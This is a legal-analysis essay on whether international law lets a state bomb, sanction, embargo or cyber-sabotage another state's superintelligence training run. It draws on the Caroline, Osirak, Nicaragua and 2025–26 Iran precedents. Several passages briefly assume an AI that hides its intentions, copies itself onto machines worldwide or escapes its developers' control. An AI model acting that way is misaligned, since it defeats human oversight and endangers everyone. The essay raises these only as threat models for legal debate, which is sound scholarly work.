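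Consent given years in advance is more doubtful. A state that ratifies the draft treaty accepts that other parties may bomb its hardware. There are two partial precedents. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, but only if its assembly decides to, whereas Article XII of the draft treaty lets a single party act. Turkey cited a 1960 treaty of guarantee when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, but lawyers still dispute whether that treaty allowed force. If a party to the draft treaty objected just before a strike, State A would have to argue that the party's earlier consent overrode its objection. State A could not make that argument against State B, which has made no such promise.

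### The Security Council and the veto

The Security Council has much wider powers than any single state. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, it first decides whether a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It can then order measures short of force, such as sanctions, or authorise military action if it thinks those measures inadequate. In 1990 it authorised states to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. A threat to the peace need not be an attack, or even a breach of the law, so the Council could lawfully authorise a strike on a training run long before the run could be called an attack.

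The UN Security Council can authorise force only if nine of its fifteen members vote in favour and none of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States vetoes it. The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes under Chapter VII, which covers the use of force. China and the United States, the two countries closest to building superintelligence, can therefore each veto the authorisation of force against their own projects.

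In 1950 the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution, which allows it to recommend collective action when a veto blocks the Security Council. The resolution would be of little help to State A, because it mentions armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and lawyers have never agreed that an Assembly recommendation can make an otherwise unlawful strike lawful.

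State A could fairly complain that the veto stops the Security Council from acting in the cases that matter most. The governments that wrote the Charter knew this, but they preferred a Council that could not act against a great power to one that might vote for war with one. Their reasoning applies as much to a data centre in Nevada or Inner Mongolia as to an army.

### Self-defence and the *Caroline*

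If State B does not consent and the Council does not act, State A has to rely on self-defence, as Article XII does. Article 51 of the Charter preserves "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The defence is collective when one state helps another that is under attack. The defending state must immediately report to the Council what it has done.

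Not every use of force is an armed attack. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice reserved the term for the gravest forms, and held that supplying weapons to rebels in another country did not qualify. The Court did not decide whether a state may strike first. Some governments hold that the word "occurs" in Article 51 of the UN Charter forbids it. The United States, Britain and many others accept that a state may act against an attack that is about to happen, and usually cite the Caroline incident of 1837 in support.

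A small steamer, the *Caroline*, was carrying men and supplies from the American side of the Niagara River to rebels in Upper Canada. One night in December, a British force crossed the river, seized the steamer at its American mooring, set it on fire and let it drift towards the falls. At least one American died. Britain claimed self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied in 1841 that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Britain's envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the test the following year and maintained that Britain had met it.

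Lawyers still apply the conditions that came from this exchange. The attack must be imminent, and force must be necessary and proportionate. According to Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), necessary means that peaceful alternatives, including diplomacy, are unavailable or exhausted. Proportionality is usually measured by what it takes to end the attack, so if cutting the power lines would stop the run, State A may not destroy the building. If State A could instead weigh its strike against human extinction, proportionality would mean very little, since almost any number of deaths is smaller.

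The *Caroline* test also separates pre-emptive force, against an attack about to happen, from preventive force, against a danger that may arise later. Governments have an interest in blurring the two. *The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI* (2025), from the Hague research institute HCSS, lists "pre-emptive self-defence" and "expanded imminence" among terms that states introduced after the September 2001 attacks to reshape the law on force. In its draft treaty, *If Anyone Builds It* proposes "pre-emptive actions to prevent the development of ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Developing ASI is not an attack, so in ordinary legal usage these actions would be preventive.

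The Nuremberg tribunal applied Webster's test to Germany's 1940 invasion of Norway. The defendants argued that Germany had invaded to forestall an Allied landing. The tribunal found that Germany had not faced an imminent landing when it made its plans, and at most had wanted to prevent one at some future date. It also rejected the claim that Germany alone could judge whether it needed to act. Like any state defending itself, State A would first have to decide for itself whether it needed to use force, but its sincere belief would not settle whether it had acted lawfully.

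This test clearly does not justify using force against State B, which has no plan to attack and whose run may last for months. State A has had time to consult its allies, try sanctions and draft the public statement that Article XII requires, so it cannot claim that it had no moment for deliberation.

Corn and Jensen reached the same result for China, a much more formidable country. In a 2024 book chapter, which they summarise in the Lieber Institute piece, they asked whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to train its AI. They concluded that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely to meet the threshold of an imminent armed attack", which rules out force in self-defence. They also argued that some sabotage short of force would break no rule, so they were not looking for reasons to leave China alone. In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Lubin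 gives a wider reason for such a result, which is that the Charter does very little to regulate how states prepare for war in peacetime, including how they develop new weapons. Lubin considers this a serious defect, particularly for military AI, and wants the law to change.

### Acting at the last chance

Corn and Jensen were writing about a contest for data and military advantage, whereas State A fears that a finished superintelligence could hide its intentions, copy itself onto machines around the world and win any conflict before its opponents knew it had started. If so, State A would not see an attack in time to respond, and a rule requiring it to wait for a visible one would permit self-defense only after State A could no longer defend itself.

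Defenders of a strike can argue that the imminence requirement is meant to ensure that a state uses force only when nothing else will work. In 1837, the nearness of an attack was a good sign of that, because a government that could see troops gathering on its border could usually wait until they moved and still defend itself. If a danger leaves no time to wait, the purpose of the rule supports acting earlier, at the last point when action can still succeed.

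This is not an eccentric reading. Most of the experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* accepted that a state may act in its "last feasible window of opportunity". In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief lawyer at the British Foreign Office, proposed judging imminence by several factors, and the British government adopted them in 2017:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
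- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity
- the likely scale of the attack and the harm it would do
- whether a later chance to act effectively, with less harm to others, is likely

If State A is right about the danger, its case could hardly be stronger on the scale of the harm and the lack of later chances to prevent it. Its case is weak on the other factors. State B has no record of armed activity, and experts disagree widely about the probability of disaster. The *Tallinn Manual* relaxes the rule about when a state may respond to an attack, but it still requires the attacker to be "clearly committed" to launching one, which means somebody must have decided to attack.

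State A could appeal instead to its own survival. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice declined to say whether using them would be unlawful when "the very survival of a State" was at stake. It does not follow that survival might also excuse a conventional raid, because the Court was discussing which weapons a state may use in self-defence, not when its right of self-defence begins.

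The larger difficulty with a closing-window rule is that any state falling behind another could use it to justify an attack. Japan's leaders attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 partly because an oil embargo and American shipbuilding meant their chances would only get worse. A country could also say it was about to lose its power to deter an attack because its rival had nearly completed a working missile shield.

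The rule would also expose State A and its allies to attack. American companies have trained models well above the draft treaty's limit. A government that shared the MIRI team's fears, and had run out of peaceful ways to act on them, could claim a right to bomb data centres in Texas. Hendrycks and Khoja might not object, since they mean MAIM to be mutual. Anyone who thinks only the United States and its allies should have this right needs a basis other than Article 51, which gives every state the same right.

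If State B learned that State A's bombers were being fuelled, it would also face an imminent armed attack, in the old, narrow sense, and could strike the airfields first. Its claim under the *Caroline* test would be better than State A's. A panel that advised the UN Secretary-General on reform in 2004 had this kind of escalation in mind. It accepted force against imminent attacks, but said that states should take arguments for preventive force to the Security Council, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

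A defender can answer by limiting the rule to irreversible dangers that would kill most of humanity, requiring strong evidence, and allowing only states that had given up the same technology to rely on it. Neither Japan in 1941 nor the country worried about a missile shield would have met these conditions. This is a better rule, and the case for writing it into a treaty deserves a hearing. It would still allow a state that had renounced superintelligence to strike American laboratories, which some supporters of a ban would accept for the sake of consistency. It also depends on agreement about the evidence. Observers can mostly agree on how many tanks are on a border, but they cannot yet agree on which training run would be fatal. Present law does not limit the right of self-defence in this way, so State A would be asking for a new rule while claiming to apply the old one.

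### Whether an accident can be an armed attack

Even a generous view of imminence assumes that an attack is coming. If the danger is that State B will lose control of its model, there may be no planned attack. The term "armed attack" suggests an intent to harm, and *agression armée*, the term in the equally authoritative French text of the Charter, suggests it more strongly.

The International Court of Justice gave some weight to intention in a 2003 case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms. The United States claimed self-defence, partly because mines had damaged ships in the Persian Gulf. In rejecting the claim, the Court said of one mine that no one had shown it was laid with the specific intention of harming American vessels.

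States have treated even grave accidents as a matter of compensation, if they have pursued them at all. Canada billed the Soviet Union after a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over northern Canada in 1978. When the Chernobyl reactor contaminated much of Europe in 1986, no government claimed that the Soviet Union had attacked it.

*Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* (Buchan, 2026) discusses intention and causation as questions that AI raises for the law. Intention may not be essential. A state may surely shoot down a missile that its neighbour launched by mistake, because the people underneath are in as much danger as if the launch had been deliberate. But bombing a factory on the grounds that it may one day produce such a missile is very different.

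State A might argue that the attacker is the AI itself, since a superintelligence could set out to kill people even if State B never wanted it to. Since 2001, many governments have accepted that a non-state group can commit an armed attack, and some, including the United States, claim that they may strike such a group inside a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. That doctrine is disputed, but if State B's model had escaped and begun killing people, State A could make a serious claim under it, and State B might well ask for State A's help. Before the training run is complete, though, State A would be defending itself against something that does not yet exist and may turn out to be harmless.

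Self-defence therefore fits the fear that a state will use AI for conquest better than the fear that its AI will cause an accident, because only a state seeking conquest could be committed to an attack. This result is uncomfortable because an accident might kill everyone. The plea of necessity is the closest the law comes to a rule for emergencies without an attacker, but it is separate from self-defence and has its own conditions.

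### From Cuba to Osirak

*If Anyone Builds It* bases Article XII on Article 51 and "longstanding precedent". That basis is correct for self-defence in general, but the draft applies the right to projects still in development, and most precedents on that point count against doing so.

In 1962, when the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, the United States used its navy to stop further deliveries. Its lawyers relied on a vote of the Organization of American States rather than on Article 51, because they did not want to treat a threatening deployment as an armed attack.

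The closest parallel to a strike on State B came on 7 June 1981, when Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. France had supplied the reactor to Iraq for research. Israel claimed self-defence, arguing that Iraq intended to make nuclear weapons with the reactor, that Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948, and that years of diplomacy had failed. It added that this was its last chance to act, because the reactor would start operating within months and bombing it after that would spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

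At the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981), Sigvard Eklund, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, challenged the factual basis for Israel's raid on the Iraqi reactor. Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970, and the agency's inspectors had accounted for all its nuclear material at their last visit in January. Eklund conceded that Iraq could in theory make perhaps eight kilograms of plutonium a year in such a reactor, but only by surrounding the core with a uranium blanket that an inspector could see. Israel said it had destroyed a hidden laboratory beneath the reactor. Eklund replied that inspectors knew the space well and that it housed the machinery for the control rods.

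The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)*, adopted unanimously, condemned Israel's raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress, but imposed no sanctions on Israel. It also recognised the "inalienable sovereign right" of all states, especially developing countries, to pursue technology for peaceful purposes. State B could quote that passage to defend its own laboratory.

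The United States voted for the resolution, though Israel was its ally. Its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, told the Council that Israel had not exhausted diplomacy, and quoted President Reagan's remark that Israel "might have sincerely believed it was a defensive move". Just Security quotes a broader statement of the American view. According to that statement, there was no evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and "the military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" is not enough by itself to justify defensive force. On that view, State A could exhaust every diplomatic option and still have no right to bomb State B, though Kirkpatrick's speech alone might suggest otherwise.

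The two cases differ in ways that favour each side. Iraq had let inspectors in. If State B refuses them, State A will find it easier than Israel did to show that peaceful means are hopeless. But Iraq was Israel's declared enemy, and State B has threatened no one.

Opinion of Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor improved after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered how far a secret Iraqi weapons programme had advanced. Dick Cheney, then the American defence secretary, thanked Israel for the raid. Some researchers concluded instead that the raid had driven Saddam Hussein to start the secret programme. Cheney's thanks are evidence that the raid came to be seen as more legitimate, but they do not make it lawful, and the UN Security Council never withdrew its condemnation.

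Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and few governments objected. This is weak evidence that the law had changed, because Israel did not acknowledge the strike until 2018, so other governments had no legal claim to accept or reject. Syria also denied that the building was a reactor.

The United States came closest to asserting a right to use force preventively in its 2002 national security strategy, which argued for acting against grave threats even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. But when it invaded Iraq the next year, it claimed authority under earlier Security Council resolutions, saying Iraq had broken the terms of a ceasefire.

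### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025, along with military sites, commanders and scientists. It told the Security Council that this was the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. The day before, the International Atomic Energy Agency had found that Iran was breaching its duties to cooperate with inspectors. American intelligence agencies thought Iran had not decided to build a warhead and was at least a year from being able to put one on a missile. On 22 June American aircraft and submarines struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

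The US Mission to the United Nations told the Security Council in its *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025) that the United States had acted in collective self-defence of Israel. It said the aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and to stop Iran "obtaining and using a nuclear weapon". That aim is preventive, but the legal case relied mostly on past events. The Mission cited more than four decades of attacks by Iran and the groups it supports, including Iran's 2024 missile attacks on Israel, and described Israel's strikes as the latest stage of an existing armed conflict. It also said that the United States had exhausted peaceful measures.

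A claim of collective self-defence depends on the defended state's own claim to self-defence, and many governments did not accept Israel's. At an emergency meeting on the day of the American strikes, Algeria, China, Iran, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone doubted or denied that the strikes were lawful. Only Israel clearly supported the United States. Several other governments said they opposed an Iranian bomb but did not clearly endorse the strikes.

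On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli forces began a much larger campaign, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and striking targets across the country while Iran and the United States were between rounds of talks mediated by Oman. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026) gave a longer list of purposes, including protecting American forces, keeping the Strait of Hormuz open to shipping and defending allies. Washington again said that it was continuing an existing armed conflict. It also argued that any judgement about how imminent the threat was "must account for" decades of Iranian conduct, going back to the seizure of the American embassy in 1979.

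The United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns* records how states reacted at the Council on the first day. Iran's delegate said the attack met none of the criteria for self-defence. Russia and Pakistan condemned it, and China called it "shocking" that the strikes had come during negotiations. Colombia warned against "selective interpretations" of self-defence and said no state may attack another to change its regime. European delegates were more guarded. France and Britain criticised Iran's government, and Britain added that it had played no part in the strikes and that only a negotiated solution could succeed. Bahrain, speaking for the Gulf states, blamed Iran for the missiles it had fired at them in retaliation.

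Lawyers were less guarded. More than a hundred experts based in the United States signed a statement about the war. Just Security's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026), which introduced the statement, called the attack a clear violation of the Charter. A lawyer who had helped to draft earlier letters of the same kind as the March letter wrote the fullest reply to it, also in Just Security. The lawyer argued that the laws of war govern how two countries at war fight, but this does not show that either was entitled to resume fighting after a ceasefire, and one had been in place since June 2025. Nor does a right of self-defence from 1979 last for 47 years. On imminence, the lawyer noted that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said shortly before the attack that Iran was "not enriching right now". The lawyer also rejected the claim that diplomacy had been exhausted, since the Omani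 mediators expected technical talks to continue the following week.

Even if the American case were sound, it would not help State A much, because it depends on a long history of violence between the parties. State A has no embassy siege or missile attack to cite, and it cannot claim to be continuing an existing war.

### Broken or changed

International law can change when states break it, but a breach alone does not change the law. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that when a state acts against a rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception within that rule, its defence confirms the rule. State practice can also affect how a treaty is read, but only if it shows that the parties agree on the new reading. The ban on force is harder to change than most rules because lawyers generally regard its core as peremptory, meaning that only another peremptory rule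 can replace it.

The strikes on Iran do not meet these conditions. In both letters the United States argued that it was responding to armed attacks and had no peaceful alternative. It did not claim a right to destroy a programme merely because it was dangerous. Many governments rejected even the narrower claim, and Spain, and at first Britain, restricted military cooperation with the United States to avoid complicity in a war they considered illegal. On this evidence, the United States and Israel broke the law, and their actions did not change it.

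The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* describes the war as part of a deliberate pattern in which the United States treats the ban on force as optional. Even the critic in Just Security expects other states to see the war as a precedent that erodes the ban. In 1981 the United States joined in condemning its own ally through Resolution 487, but it could now veto any resolution against itself. The absence of a similar resolution is therefore weak evidence of what other governments think the law is. It does show that a powerful state has little to fear from the Council, and State A might reasonably expect to go unpunished for bombing State B.

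For the law to change, a government would have to openly claim the right to destroy another state's AI project before any attack is expected, and other governments would have to accept that their rivals have this right too. Article XII comes close to claiming this right. If most states ratified it, that would be better evidence of a new rule than repeated air strikes.

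## Sanctions, chip export controls and cyber sabotage

State A can hinder State B's laboratory in many ways short of bombing it, and some of them need nobody's permission. International law normally lets State A refuse to sell its own chips, but requires State B's consent before State A can order it to stop a training run on State B's own machines. Most enforcement measures fall between these two cases, because State A withholds something of its own to change what someone else does.

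The difference between refusing to supply a state and ordering it to stop is especially hard to maintain with AI chips. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, American companies design most of the chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that etch the most advanced ones. Chips also wear out, so a country's stock would shrink without new supplies. If all these companies refuse to sell to State B, their separate refusals have much the same effect as an order to stop.

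### The rule against intervention

Pressure without force is still unlawful if it breaks the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. The standard definition comes from the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). A state intervenes unlawfully if it uses coercion over matters that the other state may "decide freely", such as its economic system or foreign policy. The Court said that coercion is particularly obvious when a state uses force or supports armed rebels, but it did not say how severe lesser pressure must be to count as coercion.

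A national AI programme seems to be a matter of free choice. The duty to prevent cross-border harm limits how State B may run one, but State B may still decide whether to have one.

It is harder to say whether refusing to trade is coercion. The United States ended its aid to Nicaragua, cut the quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 per cent, and banned trade altogether in May 1985. Nicaragua's lawyers admitted that some of these steps were lawful individually, but argued that together they amounted to intervention. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in one sentence and gave no reasons. Elsewhere in the judgment, it held that states may stop trading when they choose, unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires them to continue.

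If the United States could cut off trade with a small country whose rebels it was arming, State A can surely withhold one product. State B could answer with a declaration that the General Assembly adopted without a vote in 1970, under which no state may use economic measures to coerce another into giving up the exercise of its sovereign rights. The Court treated that declaration as evidence of customary law but never explained how a total embargo is consistent with it.

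Lawyers argued over the same point when Arab oil producers embargoed the United States and the Netherlands in 1973 over their support for Israel. The American lawyers Jordan Paust and Albert Blaustein called the embargo unlawful coercion, while the Egyptian lawyer Ibrahim Shihata defended it. No court settled the matter, but governments have continued to impose embargoes, and few accept that they need the target's consent.

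### Promises to keep trading

State A may still have signed a treaty that gives up its freedom to refuse trade. In a 1956 treaty of friendship, the United States and Nicaragua promised each other freedom of commerce, and either could end the treaty on a year's notice. The United States gave notice the day it announced its embargo, so the treaty was still in force, and the Court found that the embargo broke it.

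The treaty had an exception for measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests, and the Court insisted on judging for itself whether the embargo was necessary. It found no evidence that Nicaragua's policies had become a threat in May 1985, when they had been the same for four years. State A would have a similar problem if it tolerated State B's laboratory for years and then called it an emergency.

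World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from banning exports to one another, but they let a member take action that it "considers necessary" for its essential security. The Court contrasted this phrase with the stricter wording of the 1956 treaty. The exception applies only in certain circumstances, such as trade that supplies armed forces or an emergency in international relations. The United States holds that each government decides for itself whether it qualifies, but a WTO panel ruled in 2019 that panels may check whether an emergency exists.

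China filed a complaint about the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2022. Even a ruling in China's favour might achieve little, because the United States could appeal to a body that has had too few members to hear appeals since 2019. If State A and State B both belong to the WTO, State A therefore has some legal duties to State B, but State B would struggle to enforce them.

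### Chips made in other countries

Suppose State A stops selling chips to State B, and State C offers to sell its own. State C's factory uses machines and software from State A, so State A forbids State C to supply State B. This mainly restricts State C, which is not building anything dangerous and normally decides for itself whom it trades with. If State C never agreed to the ban, it can object to being bound without its consent.

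The United States makes this kind of rule. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. Its foreign direct product rule can extend American export law to a chip made in Taiwan if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment. After the United States applied a version of the rule to the Chinese company Huawei, TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020. In December 2024 the United States extended the approach to more foreign-made chip-making equipment, but exempted the Netherlands, Japan and other countries.

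In May 2025 the Commerce Department went further and warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American law, even outside the United States, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. A company in a third country could therefore break that law by using a Chinese chip it had bought from China.

The United States has loosened other parts of the system. In the same month it abandoned a plan to cap exports of AI chips to most of the world, including many friendly countries. In January 2026 it began to review licences for some chip sales to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

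Defenders of these rules can argue that a factory that buys American tools accepts American conditions, and can buy other tools if it dislikes those conditions. This argument is persuasive if the conditions were known at the time of sale, but less so if the United States adds them after the factory has spent billions of dollars on the tools. A company's acceptance is also not its government's consent. The *Lotus* judgment somewhat supports the United States because it left states wide freedom to apply their laws to conduct abroad, but American officials still need Taiwan's permission to inspect a factory there.

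*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests building controls into chips, such as a feature that reports a chip's location, to keep them from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. If a state discloses such a feature, buyers can accept it or go elsewhere. But a state that hides a feature that can disable chips it has already sold is interfering with the owners' property without their consent.

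In 1982, the United States tried to stop a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe by applying its export controls to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences. The European Community rejected this claim of jurisdiction, replying that international law gives a state no authority over people abroad just because they hold its goods or technology. A Dutch court ordered an American-owned company in The Hague to deliver its equipment despite the American ban, and the United States lifted the measures that November.

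The Dutch government now restricts some of ASML's exports to China under its own licensing law, after years of American pressure. Getting State C to impose the control itself is legally safer for State A, because State A then needs no authority over State C's companies, and State C's agreement is probably valid even if economic pressure produced it.

China has adopted the American method of controlling exports of goods made abroad. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain products containing as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese rare earths by value. In November it suspended the rule for a year. If the two largest economies both claim this authority, other governments will find it harder to argue that customary international law forbids the practice.

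China also restricts exports of AI technology developed at home, which is much easier to defend because any country may withhold its own inventions, subject to its trade agreements. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies. ByteDance would then have needed a Chinese licence to transfer TikTok's algorithm to an American buyer.

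### Punishing State B's trading partners

State A might instead threaten a secondary sanction, which would cut off any company trading with State B from State A's banks and customers. The purpose is to change how State C's companies behave at home. State A can say that it is still only deciding whom it deals with and that these companies are free to choose State B, but they have little real choice if State A is large enough.

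The European Union considers American sanctions unlawful when they reach its own companies. In 1996 it passed a law forbidding those companies to comply with American sanctions on Cuba and certain other countries, and in 2018 it extended the law to the sanctions that the United States had reimposed on Iran. Most large European companies left Iran anyway, because losing the American market would have cost them more. American pressure thus defeated the European policy of continuing trade with Iran, which is closer to coercion over foreign policy than State A's refusal to sell its own chips.

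The Nicaragua judgment does not settle the matter, because the Court did not consider pressure on third countries. State A may probably exclude a foreign company from its market, at least where no treaty guarantees access. It has a much weaker case for fining a foreign company over a sale that took place entirely abroad and involved none of State A's citizens, goods or banks.

Votes at the UN show a similar division. In December 2025 the General Assembly again condemned "unilateral coercive measures", its term for sanctions without Security Council approval. The vote was 122 to 56, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' record of Switzerland's votes, *abstimmungsverhalten der CH in der 80 UNO GV* (2026). Switzerland voted against, as most Western governments do. Two months earlier, a resolution against the American embargo on Cuba had passed by 165 votes to seven. Most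 EU members voted for it because they object to the embargo's effects on their own companies. Governments disagree about whether sanctions in general are lawful, but far more of them object when another state's sanctions bind their own citizens.

### The resolutions on peaceful uses

Since 2021 China has campaigned at the UN against technology denial more broadly, through a resolution on international cooperation on "peaceful uses" of technology. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021) lists 26 other sponsors of the first version, mostly developing countries but also Russia. That version passed in committee by 75 votes to 55, with 43 abstentions, and the United States voted against it. Huang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that China complained of the "abuse" of export controls.

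On 4 December 2026, Beijing time, the General Assembly adopted the resolution for the fourth time. *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman as saying that AI and other new technologies were widening the gap between rich and poor countries. He argued that developing countries have a legitimate claim to use technology peacefully, and condemned attempts to build a technological "iron curtain". He said the resolution had again passed by a large margin, but gave no figures.

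Western opponents have argued that the resolution invents a conflict between nonproliferation and peaceful use. They say export controls make it easier to share sensitive technology, because suppliers can sell with some confidence about how buyers will use it. They also fear that the resolution would weaken the groups in which supplier states coordinate controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The argument that controls help sharing works better for a licensing system that a trustworthy buyer can satisfy than for the draft superintelligence treaty, which presumes that non-parties will get no AI chips.

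Quoting the resolution would do little for State B's legal case. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and the 2021 vote was too divided to show that states believed they were already bound. In the 2026 text, the Assembly asks states to avoid restrictions inconsistent with their own international obligations, according to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026). A state with no obligation to sell chips could vote for that wording and keep its controls.

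### Seizure and cyber sabotage

Refusing to sell chips is very different from taking or damaging chips that State B already owns. On the high seas, a ship is normally under the sole authority of the country whose flag it flies, so State A needs that country's permission to board the ship and seize its cargo. In December 2002, Spanish forces acting on American intelligence stopped a ship near Yemen and found hidden North Korean Scud missiles. The ship was flying no flag, which justified the boarding. But Yemen had bought the missiles, and the United States let them go because no rule forbade the sale.

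Cyber sabotage raises harder questions because it ranges from corrupting data to destroying a building full of machines. Hendrycks and colleagues include the whole range in one deterrence strategy, but the legal rules differ across that range. Most lawyers compare the effects of a cyber operation with those of conventional weapons, so code that destroyed State B's hardware would probably count as force, and State A would need to justify it as self-defence. The first *Tallinn Manual* classes Stuxnet, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, as a use of force. Lawyers still disagree about whether an operation that leaves machines intact but useless is also force.

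In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, Corn and Jensen say that corrupting China's training data would probably not be force. They compare sabotage to espionage, which no general rule of international law forbids. They argue that whether sabotage violates the rule against intervention depends on the result the saboteur intends. An operation would be coercive if it were meant to dictate China's actions or deprive China of "some protected prerogative". They conclude that a carefully designed operation might break no rule, but that each case would depend on factors such as where the data came from and how much it mattered to the project.

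The comparison with espionage is not very convincing, because a spy who copies a model leaves the owner with a working model. The proposed test for coercion also supports State A less than its proponents suggest. State A would sabotage the training run to stop State B from having the model at all. If developing AI is a protected prerogative, State A would be taking it away, whereas an operation that only slowed a competitor might be easier to defend. Some lawyers object that secret sabotage cannot coerce anyone, since a government cannot give in to a demand it never heard. But Britain, which takes a fairly permissive view of cyber operations, said in 2022 that coercion can include depriving a state of control over matters it may decide freely.

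France and the African Union reject the permissive view because they hold that sovereignty is itself a rule, which one state can break by hacking another even if it coerces no one. France said in 2019 that a foreign state breaches its sovereignty by penetrating French systems or producing effects on French territory by digital means. The African Union took a similar position in 2024 and refused to exempt operations that do little harm. Britain has denied since 2018 that such a separate rule exists. If France and the African Union are right, nearly any successful sabotage of State B's training run would be unlawful without State B's consent or a legal excuse.

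### Countermeasures

One excuse is that State B broke the law first, in which case State A might take countermeasures to make it comply. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set out the conditions. State A would first have to call on State B to comply and offer to negotiate, although it could take urgent steps to protect its rights. Its response could not involve force. It would have to be proportionate to the injury, be reversible as far as possible, and end when State B complied.

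In 1997, the International Court of Justice applied the test of proportionality strictly in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia. Hungary had wrongfully abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting most of the river through a canal on its own side of the border. The Court found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource.

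If State B has broken no rule, State A may not take countermeasures against it. In the Lieber Institute piece, Corn and Jensen reach much the same conclusion about China, since they think AI research will rarely be a wrong against the United States. State A's best argument is that State B breached its duty of care, perhaps by refusing to assess the danger or consult its neighbours. State A could then suspend a trade agreement until State B complied. But if State B seriously assessed the danger, consulted everyone it should have and took every precaution due care required, State A would have to lift its measures even if State B then went ahead with the run, because countermeasures cannot create a ban on it.

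State A also has to show that it is entitled to respond. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that only the alleged victims, such as El Salvador, could have taken proportionate countermeasures against Nicaragua, and that the United States could not do so on their behalf. In 2001, the International Law Commission left open whether uninjured states might take countermeasures against a state that breaches a duty owed to all states.

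Since then, state practice has moved in State A's favour. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments that Russia had not attacked froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank reserves. Many lawyers defend the freeze as a countermeasure by states that were not directly injured. Governments still disagree about cyber operations. In 2019 Estonia said that other states may join a victim's countermeasures, while France said they may not. State A could also argue that a danger to everyone makes it a victim too, but State B's carelessness has not yet harmed State A.

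### The plea of necessity

Necessity suits State A's fear of an accident better, because it does not require State B to have done anything wrong. Under the Commission's articles, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously damage an essential interest of the state it harms, or of the international community as a whole. A state that helped create the emergency cannot rely on necessity. Germany and the Netherlands have said that necessity can apply to cyber operations.

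The Commission's examples include the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground outside British waters off Cornwall in 1967. After attempts to salvage the leaking ship failed, British aircraft bombed it to burn off the remaining oil, and nobody protested. Britain had destroyed foreign property to prevent a disaster even though Liberia had done nothing to Britain. But the crew had gone, the wreck was in no other country's territory, and anyone could see the oil.

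The Danube case is closer to State B's. Hungary claimed it had abandoned the dam project because the dams would damage its drinking water and wildlife. The Court accepted that environmental protection could be an essential interest, and that a distant peril can still be imminent if its distance makes it "not thereby any less certain and inevitable". The plea failed because Hungary's fears were too uncertain and it had other ways to deal with them. Hungary had also helped cause the situation.

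State A can therefore act before disaster is close if it can show that disaster is coming. It might be able to show this if State B's own engineers reported that the model was escaping their control and their government refused to shut it down. It probably could not show this at the start of an ordinary training run, because experts disagree about whether such a run would be dangerous. State A would also have to show that talks, inspections and an appeal to the Security Council could not work in time. If State A's companies had spent years racing to build the same technology, State B could say that State A helped create the emergency.

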